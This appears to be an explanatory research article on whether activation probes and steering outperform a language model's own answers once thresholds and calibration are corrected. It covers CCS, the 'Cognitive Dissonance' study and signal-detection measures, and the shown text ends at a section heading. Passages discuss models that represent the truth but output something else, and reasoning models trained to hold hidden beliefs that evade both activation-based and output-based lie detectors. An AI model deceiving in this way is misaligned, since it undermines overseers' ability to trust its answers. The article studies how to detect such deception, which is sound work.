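# Do interpretability methods still beat a model's own outputs once calibration is controlled?

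## Ranking, thresholds and calibration: three ways a score can improve

A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers, each of which produces lists of numbers called activations. The last layer converts these into a score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Interpretability researchers study activations partly to understand how a model arrives at its output. If the activations also contain signs that an answer is false, developers can use them to catch errors that aren't apparent from the answer.

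Many papers report that a classifier reading the activations picks out false statements better than the model does when asked directly, or that editing the activations makes the model's answers more accurate. These comparisons can mislead because a yes-or-no answer comes from applying a cut-off to a graded score, and the cut-off may be badly placed. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which a small model's logits rank most valid conclusions above the invalid ones, but the model answers YES to every logic question, so almost any method would beat its answers.

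A score can improve because it ranks the cases better, because its threshold is better placed, or because its probabilities are closer to the actual frequencies. Only better ranking requires new information about the individual case. Moving a threshold or rescaling a probability requires some labelled examples but no access to the model's activations.

### Internal methods and the baselines they compete with

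A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a frozen model's activations to predict a label, such as whether a statement is true. The probe in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) has a typical design. It pools the activations over all the tokens of a text, for instance by averaging them, then takes a weighted sum of the result as the chance that a forecast is correct. Training on labelled examples sets the weights, which finds a useful direction and also fits the probe's scale and cut-off to the task, while the model's raw answer gets no such fitting.

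Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or removing one, while the model runs and recording how its behaviour changes. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) took the direction between two class means under a Yes/No format and added it three quarters of the way through the network. Each unit of dose moved the logits by about 2.39 in favour of the response that means "correct", while random directions of matched size moved them by 0.0001. Going from a dose of −1 to +1 raised the share of "correct" verdicts by 9.3 percentage points. Steering that raises every score by a similar amount has the same effect on the answers as lowering the threshold.

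Latent knowledge usually means information that a researcher can read from a model's activations but that does not show in the model's answers. Whether knowledge counts as latent depends on which of the model's several outputs the researcher has looked at.

The crudest output baseline is the sampled answer, the yes or no that the model writes. That answer depends on the answer margin, which is the logit of YES minus the logit of NO. Villuri and colleagues explain that if the decoder may choose only between these two tokens and takes the likelier one, the answer is yes when the margin is above zero and no when it is below. (In free text, a model can also write neither word, which is a separate failure.) They add that information about the truth can be lost, but not gained, between the final activations and the margin, and again between the margin and the answer. A probe on those activations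 may therefore outperform the margin, and the margin may outperform the answer.

Another baseline is the model's probability that an answer is true. Here the experimenter shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads off the probability of YES. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, write it as

p(YES) = q(YES) / [q(YES) + q(NO)],

where q adds up the next-token probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict. With one token per verdict this is the logistic function of the margin m, p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so the probability and the margin put the cases in exactly the same order. Stated confidence, finally, is a probability that the model writes out as text, such as "70%". It requires no access to logits, which makes it the only graded baseline for many commercial systems, and nothing guarantees that it agrees with the model's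 own token probabilities.

### The same ranking with two different accuracies

A threshold is the cut-off above which a score counts as a yes. The offset is the distance between the threshold and the middle of the whole distribution of scores, often in standard deviations. Discrimination is how well the score ranks positive cases above negative ones, wherever the threshold lies. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve one sweeps the threshold across all its possible values and plots the share of positive cases above it against the share of negative cases above it. The area has a simpler reading as a bet on pairs:

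AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋),

where s₊ is the score of a random positive case and s₋ that of a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. (It also has a meaning in terms of how many errors a reviewer catches at different workloads, as Gulati and Wunder prove.)

Psychologists have long separated the same two things under the names sensitivity and criterion. Let H be the hit rate, the share of positive cases that get a yes, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of negative cases that get a yes. With z for the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

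d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A high d′ means the observer tells the two kinds of case apart. A positive c means the observer is reluctant to say yes, and a negative c means the observer is ready to. The equations can also be solved for the hit and false-alarm rates. In the signal-detection model in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), the hit rate is Φ(d′/2 − c) and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

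Suppose that half of the statements are true and that a model's margins are normally distributed with variance 1, with a mean of 4 for true statements and 2 for false ones. The natural threshold of 0 lies below nearly all the margins. The best threshold is 3, halfway between the means.

| | Threshold at 0 | Threshold at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True statements that get a yes | 99.997% | 84.1% |
| False statements that get a yes | 97.7% | 15.9% |
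| Accuracy | 51.1% | 84.1% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2 | 2 |
| Criterion c | −3 | 0 |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| AUROC of the yes/no answer | 0.51 | 0.84 |

The AUROC of 0.92 follows from the pair definition. The difference between a random true margin and a random false one has mean 2 and variance 2, so it is positive with probability Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92. This calculation does not use the threshold. Applying any strictly increasing function g to the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, because g(a) > g(b) exactly when a > b. Subtracting 3 from every margin is such a function, but it changes accuracy by 33 percentage points because accuracy depends on where each score lies relative to a fixed threshold.

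Thresholding, the last row of the table, is also an increasing map, but only weakly so: it sends thousands of different margins to the same value, which turns their order into ties. For a yes/no answer, the AUROC reduces to the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate, which on balanced data is the accuracy. Gulati and Wunder describe the sampled verdict as a one-bit degradation of the continuous probability and leave it out of their main results for that reason. Comparing a probe's AUROC with the AUROC of the model's written answers therefore doesn't remove the threshold problem. The comparison avoids it only when the baseline is also a graded score.

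Accuracy can also make models with different thresholds look alike. Dong and colleagues compared two open models on a benchmark about when to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had similar balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) and about equal sensitivity to whether the tool was needed, but their criteria for calling it were opposite. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, whether or not it was needed.

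If the scores in each class are normal with equal variance, d′ can be computed from AUROC as √2 · z(AUROC). In the example, √2 · z(0.92) gives a d′ of 2. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how models judge whether a text is AI-written, computes d′ this way, from the whole ranking. Computing d′ from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates is less reliable. A model that answers yes to everything has H = F = 1, where z is infinite, so researchers have to add a small correction to the counts. And if the equal-variance assumption fails, moving the threshold will change the computed d′ even though the ranking stays the same.

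### Calibration and what the Brier score contains

A set of probabilities is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that answers given a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) compared a small, older type of image classifier with a 110-layer one and found the deeper network more accurate but much too confident. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki et al., 2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering and found that the probabilities they gave their answers were a poor match for how often those answers were right. For example, T5 wrongly gave "respiration" a probability of 1.00 as the process that produces oxygen and sugar.

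The most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the n predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with the bin sizes as weights:

ECE = Σ (n_k / n) · |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

ECE is easy to compute, but it can overstate a forecaster's quality. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) points out that a forecaster who always predicts the overall frequency has an ECE of zero. The choice of bins can also affect how reliable forecasts appear. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots a set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and shows that using 9, 10 or 11 bins gives drastically different pictures of their reliability.

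The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0; lower is better. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by giving the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that the error rate is proper but not strictly so, because it depends only on which side of ½ a probability falls, so forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same score.

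What makes the Brier score useful here is that it splits into parts. Put the predictions into bins, let w_k be the share of cases in bin k, p_k the stated probability there, q_k the observed frequency and ȳ the frequency overall. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) goes through the algebra step by step. Within a bin the expected penalty is (p_k − q_k)² + q_k(1 − q_k). Averaging over the bins and rearranging the second term gives

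Brier = Σ w_k (p_k − q_k)² − Σ w_k (q_k − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

The sum containing p_k is the reliability term, which despite its name measures miscalibration, so lower is better. The subtracted sum is the resolution, which measures how much outcomes differ between bins. The remaining term is the uncertainty, the score from always forecasting the overall frequency. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits the split to Murphy (1973) and uses the uncertainty term as a benchmark that any useful forecast should beat.

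If a model states a confidence of 0.9 for 50 answers, of which 70% are right, and 0.6 for another 50, of which 40% are right, its Brier score is 0.265. Reliability adds 0.04 to the score, because both confidences are 0.2 too high. Resolution subtracts 0.0225, because the two groups' accuracies are 0.15 above and below the overall accuracy of 0.55. Uncertainty adds 0.2475. The model therefore scores worse than a constant forecast of 0.55, which doesn't distinguish between answers and would have scored 0.2475.

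Replacing 0.9 with 0.7 and 0.6 with 0.4 eliminates the reliability term, lowering the Brier score to 0.225 and the ECE from 0.2 to 0. If somebody uses the confidences to accept every answer above 0.5 and reject the rest, the share of right decisions rises from 55% to 65%, because the weaker group now falls below the threshold. The AUROC stays at 0.65. Resolution is also unchanged, since it depends only on the observed frequencies and the make-up of the groups, and relabelling a group changes neither. To get a Brier score below 0.225, a method would have to tell right answers from wrong ones among answers with the same stated confidence, which a probe might do but a better map from stated confidence to probability can't.

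### Recalibration methods

Recalibration fits a simple function that corrects a score without adding information about the individual case. The four versions that recur in the literature all need labelled examples, which should be separate from those in the final test.

Threshold fitting, the simplest of the three, means choosing the cut-off that gives the best accuracy on the labelled examples while leaving the scores themselves unchanged. If the probabilities are already calibrated, no search is needed, because the best cut-off follows from how bad each kind of error is. Silva Filho and colleagues calculate that the threshold should be 0.8 when a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative.

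Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number, the temperature, which the experimenter chooses to minimise the log loss (the average negative log of the probability the model gave to the correct answer). Guo and colleagues made it popular for neural networks after finding that it worked surprisingly well on most of their datasets. It softens or sharpens probabilities but never changes which option ranks highest, and Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property. This makes it useful for correcting overconfidence, but it cannot correct an offset. In the example with margins around 4 and 2, no temperature moves a positive margin below zero, so accuracy stays at 51%. A comparison that controls for calibration through temperature scaling alone therefore leaves the threshold unchanged.

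Platt scaling also allows a shift. It passes the score s through a logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−(as + b))), and fits the slope a and the intercept b to the labels. The logistic shape is correct when the scores in each class are normal with the same variance. For the margins in the example, the exact solution is a = 2 and b = −6, which gives a probability of ½ at a margin of 3, where the model's own probability is 0.95.

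Isotonic regression assumes no formula and fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. The algorithm sorts the cases by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency would otherwise go down. It can correct distortions that a logistic curve can't, but it needs more labelled data, and it creates ties by giving whole ranges of scores the same value. Its first and last steps can be exactly 0 and 1.

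Ties introduced by recalibration can make predictions much worse. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a method that sorts each class's probabilities into fixed bins and replaces them with the class's observed frequency in the bin. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, the method cut the miscalibration term to less than a tenth of its former size. But it lost so much of the ordering that accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3% and the Brier score more than doubled. A smoothed isotonic fit, with the class probabilities rescaled to add up to one, kept accuracy at 77.3% and improved the Brier score slightly. Recalibrating an output baseline by coarse binning may therefore weaken it and give the probe an unfair advantage.

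Some legitimate ways to get more out of a model's outputs are not recalibration, because they use more than the score. Jiang and colleagues tried temperature scaling, but they also fine-tuned the model and trained decision trees that used the length of the question and how unusual its wording was. After fine-tuning, T5 gave "photosynthesis" a probability of 0.83 in the example above and "respiration" 0.14. The order of the answers changed because the model changed. A strong baseline might well include both fine-tuning and decision trees.

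Correcting the scale before comparing has a precedent in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), which compared models before and after temperature scaling because differences in overall confidence can hide the trends of interest. Such corrections are of limited use when the ranking itself is poor. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that matches measurement faults to repairs, lists bias and miscalibration as repairable after the fact and poor discrimination as a reason to replace or retrain. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, likewise found that rescaling scores with an increasing function does little for systems that abstain when unsure, because these depend on how the cases are ranked.

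### Corrections that do change a ranking

All of this holds only when the same map applies to every case. Suppose the margins above come from one wording of a prompt, and a second wording, just as common, adds 4 to every margin. Within each wording the AUROC is still 0.92, but the pooled AUROC drops to 0.73 because false statements under the second wording (mean 6) usually outrank true statements under the first (mean 4). Subtracting each wording's mean margin brings the pooled AUROC back to 0.92 without using any activations.

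Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) state in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* the general rule that applying a different increasing map to each group's scores can change a pooled AUROC, while applying the same map to every group cannot. One score they constructed ranks perfectly within each of ten equally common groups but has an AUROC of only 0.55 when the groups are pooled. They found the effect in real data too, when they compared 35 ways of scoring one language model's uncertainty on 11,019 question-answering outputs. In 66 comparisons, one method won on each of the four tasks separately but lost under some mixture of them. Giving each method the same distribution of scores in every task removed all 66 reversals.

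Answer options behave like prompts in this respect. For a single yes/no question format, a general preference for YES adds the same constant to every margin, so it doesn't affect the ranking. But if a model favours whichever of four options is labelled A, subtracting that preference shifts only a quarter of the option scores, so different options win and the pooled order changes. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) notes that temperature scaling preserves the ranking of cases when there are two options, but this isn't guaranteed with three. For example, a question with logits 2, 0 and 0 has a top probability of 0.79, and one with logits 1.5, 0 and −5 has a top probability of 0.82. Halving the temperature changes these to 0.965 and 0.953, which reverses their order.

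A probe can learn to correct for differences between prompts during training. If it has a higher AUROC than the pooled margin, it may have found information the margin lacks, or its lead may come entirely from a few constants that anyone could have estimated from the outputs. The second possibility weakens the evidence that internal methods outperform output methods. It seems fairest to include a per-prompt correction in the output baseline and to report the result with and without it.

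### The surviving gain

Write I for the performance of the internal method, B for that of the output baseline as it comes, and B* for the same baseline after recalibration on the labels that the internal method also used. All three refer to the same held-out cases and the same metric. Then

raw gain = I − B

surviving gain = I − B*

surviving share = (I − B*) / (I − B)

with the signs reversed for metrics such as the Brier score, where lower is better. In the example with 100 answers, a probe with a Brier score of 0.205 would have a raw gain of 0.060 over the stated confidence and a surviving gain of 0.020, a share of one third. For steering, I is the performance of the steered model and B* that of the unsteered model with a fitted threshold.

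The share is useful for comparing papers, but it is mostly noise when the raw gain is small. If a probe is right in 86% of cases, the baseline in 85% and the recalibrated baseline in 85.3%, the share is 70%. If the probe's accuracy is half a point lower, which happens by chance in any test of ordinary size, the share drops to 40%. The share is negative if the recalibrated baseline overtakes the probe, and it exceeds 100% if the fitted map overfits the training labels and makes the baseline worse on the test cases. The difference I − B* has none of these problems and should be reported first.

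The share of a gain that survives recalibration isn't comparable across metrics, either. With the earlier margins, whose means are 4 and 2, a probe with d′ = 3 and a well-placed threshold is right in 93.3% of cases. That is 42 percentage points better than the raw answers but only 9 points better than the margin with a fitted threshold, so 22% of the gain survives. On AUROC, the same probe scores 0.983 against the margin's 0.921, and the whole gain survives because a single strictly increasing map doesn't change AUROC. On ECE, recalibration brings the baseline close to zero more or less by construction, so almost none of the gain can survive. Choosing AUROC or ECE therefore settles the answer before anyone looks at the data. Accuracy and the Brier score leave the question open, since a fitted map can improve the baseline on both but can't bring it to a perfect score.

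## Early truth probes compared with the model's own answers, 2022 to 2023

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, compared the accuracy of a probe with that of language models' own answers to yes-or-no questions. They worried that a model trained to imitate people, or to win their approval, will repeat human mistakes even if its activations carry better information. People can't supply correct labels for questions they get wrong, so the probe had to learn without labels. It answered 71.2% of the questions correctly on average, while the models answered 62.8% correctly. Burns and colleagues also tried adjusting the models' thresholds for answering yes, which lets readers calculate how much of the probe's 8.4-point gain remains after this adjustment.

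### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the experimenter writes one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", runs the model on each, and records the activations at the last token. The most obvious difference between these activations comes from the final word. To remove it, the experimenter subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "No" texts. The remaining difference within a pair should then mostly reflect which text is true.

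A linear probe with a logistic curve turns the centred activations into p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻, the probability that the "No" text is true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would meet this condition without distinguishing anything, so the other term adds a penalty that shrinks as the smaller probability approaches zero. This penalty is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, but only 0.0025 when they are 0.95 and 0.05.

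The CCS probe answers yes if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above ½, that is, if p⁺ > p⁻. Because the logistic curve is increasing, this depends only on whether θ·(x⁺ − x⁻) is positive, where θ is the probe's direction and x⁺ and x⁻ are the centred activations. The probe's intercept cancels, and centring makes the average of x⁺ − x⁻ zero. The threshold therefore lies at the mean of the probe's scores, so the probe can't answer yes to every question it was centred on. A model's raw answers have no such threshold correction, so comparing CCS with them gives the correction to only one side.

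CCS training can't determine which side of the threshold means "true", because exchanging p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues used labels to decide, scoring both possibilities on the test set and keeping the better one, although they also describe a way to decide without labels.

### Correcting a model's preference for one answer

Burns and colleagues preferred to compare CCS with a corrected version of the models' answers. The correction is a variant of one in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), where Zhao, Wallace and colleagues studied GPT-3 with prompts that contain a few solved examples. They found that accuracy depended heavily on details that shouldn't matter. For instance, reversing the order of two example film reviews lowered the accuracy of the smallest GPT-3 they tested from 88.5% to 51.3% when it judged whether other reviews were positive.

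Zhao and colleagues traced this instability to a bias toward answers that are frequent in the prompt, appear near its end, or are common in the model's training text. This bias usually shifted the whole output distribution. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave most reviews a high probability of being positive, including many negative ones, but raising the threshold for a positive label from 0.5 to 0.68 would have made it right 94% of the time.

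Zhao and colleagues estimated such a threshold without labelled examples by replacing the review with a meaningless input such as "N/A". Under one prompt, GPT-3 rated "N/A" as 61.8% likely to be positive. They then divided each answer's probability by its probability on the meaningless input and chose the answer with the larger result. With two answers, this procedure, which they call contextual calibration, here raises the threshold for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.618, which is equivalent to subtracting 0.48 from the answer margin. They note that their aim differs from statistical calibration, which tries to match probabilities to observed frequencies.

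On AG News, which sorts news stories into four topics, the correction raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% when the prompt contained no examples. It also came close to the best rescaling that Zhao and colleagues could fit with labelled data on that dataset. But on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it lowered the same model's accuracy from 66.2% to 65.5% with eight examples in the prompt. The effect also depends on which meaningless input is used. On film reviews with one example in the prompt, "the" raised accuracy from 66.5% to 69.1%, and "the man." raised it to 79.4%.

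Burns and colleagues dropped the meaningless input. If l₊ and l₋ are the logits of the two answers, their corrected baseline says yes when

l₊ > l₋ + γ,

with γ chosen so that half of the questions get a yes. This needs a batch of questions but no labels. It does assume that half of the correct answers are yes, which was true here because Burns and colleagues had balanced every dataset. (If 62% of the correct answers were yes, even a model that ranked the questions perfectly could reach only 88%.) Since CCS also centres its scores, the balanced baseline is its natural competitor.

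### How much of the lead was left

The experiments covered six models and ten datasets: IMDB and Amazon reviews, AG News and DBpedia topics, RTE and QNLI for inference between sentences, COPA and Story-Cloze for story completion, BoolQ for reading comprehension, and PIQA for common sense. Burns and colleagues used 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from COPA), with 60% for training and the rest for testing. They averaged results over about nine prompts per dataset, all zero-shot, meaning that they contained no solved examples. As an upper bound, they trained a logistic regression on the same activations with the correct labels.

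| Model | Zero-shot (%) | Balanced zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | Logistic regression (%) | CCS minus balanced (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 | −2.2 |
| DeBERTa | 68.6 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 | +2.2 |
| GPT-J | 53.2 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 | +5.7 |
| T5 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 | +12.7 |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 | +1.7 |
| Mean of these five | 62.8 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 | +4.0 |
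| T0 | 87.9 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 | −12.9 |

The five-model mean excludes T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Burns and colleagues put the benefit of balancing at about 5 points, and in this mean it is 4.4. Subtracting that from CCS's 8.4-point gain leaves 4.0 points, or 48%.

Nearly two thirds of CCS's remaining lead over the balanced baseline comes from T5. Without that model, the lead is less than 2 points. But CCS's accuracy depended less on how the question was worded. Its standard deviation across prompts was 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the balanced baseline.

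T5 and UnifiedQA have an encoder that processes the question and a decoder that writes the answer. CCS read the encoder in both models, so it may have picked up information that the decoder later lost. An experiment with misleading prompts supports this. Burns and colleagues preceded each question with a series of absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's balanced accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the encoder rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS on the decoder fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, much like the model's answers. Because the model's 70.9% is already balanced, a badly placed threshold is unlikely to explain why it was almost 13 points below CCS on the encoder.

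It's less clear that UnifiedQA encoded the correct answers internally but imitated the wrong ones in its prompt. Burns and colleagues saw similar behaviour when the preceding answers were correct, so the unfamiliar text may have disrupted the decoder's output. The prefix also changed the other five models' balanced accuracy by at most a little over 3 points.

Logistic regression, the probe trained with labels, has a much more secure lead. It beats the raw answers by 20.9 points and the balanced answers by 16.5, so 79% of its gain remains after balancing, and it is at least 9 points ahead on each of the five models. The balanced baseline had no labels, but fitting its threshold to them probably wouldn't close much of the gap. The data are balanced, so if the margins for the two kinds of question have a similar spread, the threshold that gives half of them a yes is already close to the best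 one. T0 is the exception. Its balanced answers are exactly as accurate as logistic regression (90.5%), so the probe's 2.6-point gain over the raw answers disappears. Perhaps training on a task makes the output reflect most of what a linear probe could find.

### What CCS turned out to detect

Even the remaining 4 points may not reflect knowledge of the truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the CCS loss equally well by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For a property h with value 1 or 0, the probe can output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. These probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero.

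Farquhar and colleagues then showed that this can happen in practice. When they randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about film reviews, CCS fell to chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and in many training runs it identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic test, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the film, and CCS learned to predict Alice's opinion. They conclude that CCS finds whichever feature is most prominent in the activations.

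*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) helps to explain why by removing each part of the CCS loss in turn. On statements about Spanish–English translations, CCS was 99% accurate. Removing the consistency term lowered this only to 96%, but removing the confidence term lowered it to 64%. The confidence term rewards extreme probabilities, which pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. Truth is often such a direction when the two texts differ only in their answer, but not always. On Llama-2-7b, CCS was 99% accurate on the locations of cities and 54% accurate on RTE. Burns and colleagues had already found that taking the direction of greatest variance in x⁺ − x⁻ gave an average accuracy of 70.1%, about one point below CCS.

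Choosing whichever sign scores better on the test set also inflates the accuracy of weak probes. Roger (2023) found in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that untrained probes with random directions averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. Burns replied, fairly, that going from 75% to 95% still cuts errors by a factor of five, but 50% is clearly the wrong baseline for this method.

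Comparing methods by AUROC avoids the threshold problem. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 methods for detecting false model-written answers on 17 datasets. With Llama-3.2-3B, CCS had an AUROC of 0.57, below the average of 0.66 for scores based on output probabilities. Probes trained with labels again did better. On question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, the supervised probe SAPLMA reached 0.81, which was 0.05 above the best output-based score. The weakness of CCS therefore seems to come from learning without labels, not from the activations.

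### The 2023 study of queries and probes

By 2023 some researchers had taken the fact that probes outperformed models' own answers as a sign that models lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested this interpretation on GPT2-XL and GPT-J in *Cognitive Dissonance*. They queried each model by putting the question in a prompt and reading the probabilities of the possible answers. They also used labels to train a linear probe on the model's activations. The questions came from BoolQ, SciQ (school science) and CREAK (true and false claims about well-known people and things), with one prompt in each experiment.

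| GPT-J | Query accuracy (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Raw gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK | 50.4 | 71.0 | 20.6 |
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.5 | 0.7 |
| SciQ | 84.1 | 88.6 | 4.5 |

To find the source of these gains, Liu and colleagues plotted the query's probability for the right answer against the probe's for each question. They distinguished three kinds of disagreement. In confabulation, the query is wrong and the probe is unsure, so the probe gains only a little, by being less confident. In deception, the query is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right, as one would expect if the model represented the truth but output something else. In heterogeneity, the query and the probe are good at different questions, and the probe is more accurate overall if it is better on more of them.

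Deception was rare. Confabulation and heterogeneity accounted for much more of the disagreement. The plots were roughly symmetrical, with no notable cluster of questions in the corner where deception would appear.

Liu and colleagues also drew reliability plots, which compare confidence with the share of right answers, and found that the probes were well calibrated but the queries were not. In a talk on the paper, Casper said that the probes' advantage likely comes from better calibration, and attributed this to the probe having learned from many labelled examples of the task while the model had seen none. As a control, the team fine-tuned the model on labelled examples, and its answers then beat the probe. Casper also mentioned unpublished runs that replaced the labels with a contrast-consistency objective and had the same outcome.

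### Whether calibration explains the probes' advantage

The evidence supports part of this account. If training on the same labels makes the answers more accurate than the probe, there is little reason to think that the activations held knowledge that was missing from the model's answers. But the study doesn't directly test the separate claim about calibration, because Liu and colleagues didn't recalibrate the queries and measure their accuracy again.

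Poor calibration doesn't always reduce accuracy. Suppose a query gives a probability of 0.99 to statements that are true 80% of the time and 0.01 to statements that are true 20% of the time. These probabilities are badly overconfident, but ½ is still the best threshold, so correcting them wouldn't change any answers. Recalibration raises accuracy only where the stated probability and the observed frequency are on opposite sides of ½, as with the earlier example's answers that had a confidence of 0.6 but were right only 40% of the time. A reliability plot can reveal such a region, but one curve can be farther from the diagonal than another without having one.

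This matters most for CREAK. An accuracy of 50.4% could mean that GPT-J's margins contain almost no information about which claims are true, in which case no threshold would help and nearly all of the 20.6-point gap would remain. It could also mean that the margins rank the claims well but lie almost entirely on one side of zero, as in the earlier example where an accuracy of 51% went with an AUROC of 0.92. We can't tell which from the accuracy alone. The BoolQ result isn't informative either. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are yes, so unless Liu and colleagues rebalanced the questions, always answering yes would have scored about as well as the query or the probe.

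The best evidence on GPT-J comes from Burns and colleagues, who did move its threshold. This balancing raised its accuracy from 53.2% to 56.0%, while logistic regression on its activations reached 78.1%. The supervised probe's lead over the model's own answers therefore shrank from 24.9 points to 22.1, which is 89% of the original lead. The datasets and prompts were different, so this doesn't settle what would have happened on CREAK, but it suggests that a shifted threshold explains a small part of GPT-J's low accuracy.

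Fine-tuning can't replace the missing test. It changes the weights, so it can improve the ranking of the answers as well as their calibration, and the control doesn't show which improved. The probe and the fine-tuned model both learned from labels, so Casper's contrast between many examples and none may explain the results better than calibration does.

The ensemble result is also evidence that calibration doesn't fully explain the probe's advantage. Liu and colleagues found that a weighted average of the query's and the probe's probabilities can be more accurate than either alone if the weight is chosen well. If the probe were just a recalibrated query, its probability would be an increasing function of the query's. Any weighted average of the two would then rank the questions in the same order as the query alone, so it could not be more accurate than the query with its best threshold. The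 average could still be more accurate than the probe if the probe's threshold were poor, but training had already fitted that threshold to the labels. The query and the probe therefore probably carry partly different information.

The final activations contain all the information in the answer margin, so a probe that misses some of it either uses a different layer or was trained on too few examples to recover it.

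Liu and colleagues used only one prompt per experiment, which adds another uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues could move GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews between 54% and 93% just by reordering the examples in the prompt, so the size of a probe's lead over a single prompt is partly luck. Better prompts can also raise the baseline without any fitting. The post *How well do truth probes generalise?* describes about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, many of them did worse than prompting the model to be calibrated.

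Even the count of deceptive cases depends on calibration. If a model gives YES a probability of 0.95 whatever the question, the right answer to every false statement gets only 0.05, and each one the probe confidently gets right counts as deception. After recalibration, the model's answer would look merely uncertain, and the disagreement would no longer count. Conversely, a query whose probabilities all stay near ½ can't produce a case that counts as deception, even if its ranking is systematically wrong. The three kinds of disagreement would be easier to interpret if the queries had been recalibrated before the plots were drawn.

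GPT-J and GPT2-XL were also not trained to deceive, so finding little deception in them isn't surprising. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) used 13 reasoning models trained to hold hidden beliefs, and the models' written reasoning confirmed that they held them. Detectors based on activations and on output probabilities both did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. An empty corner in a plot like Liu and colleagues' could therefore also mean that the probe fails to detect lies.

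The 2023 study did not measure how much of the gain remains once calibration is controlled. Villuri and colleagues measured this in 2026 with a small model that always answers yes. Other researchers have based claims of hidden knowledge on how a model ranks several answers to the same question, a ranking that doesn't change when every answer's score shifts by the same amount.

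## A small model that always answers yes

Qwen3-0.6B, an open 0.6-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions that Villuri and colleagues gave it. The right answer was no for half of them, so the model scored 50%, while a probe on its activations was right 89.8% of the time. The researchers also measured the model's answer margin and fitted a threshold to it, so we can work out how much of the probe's 39.8-point lead a better threshold would remove.

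### The questions and the probe

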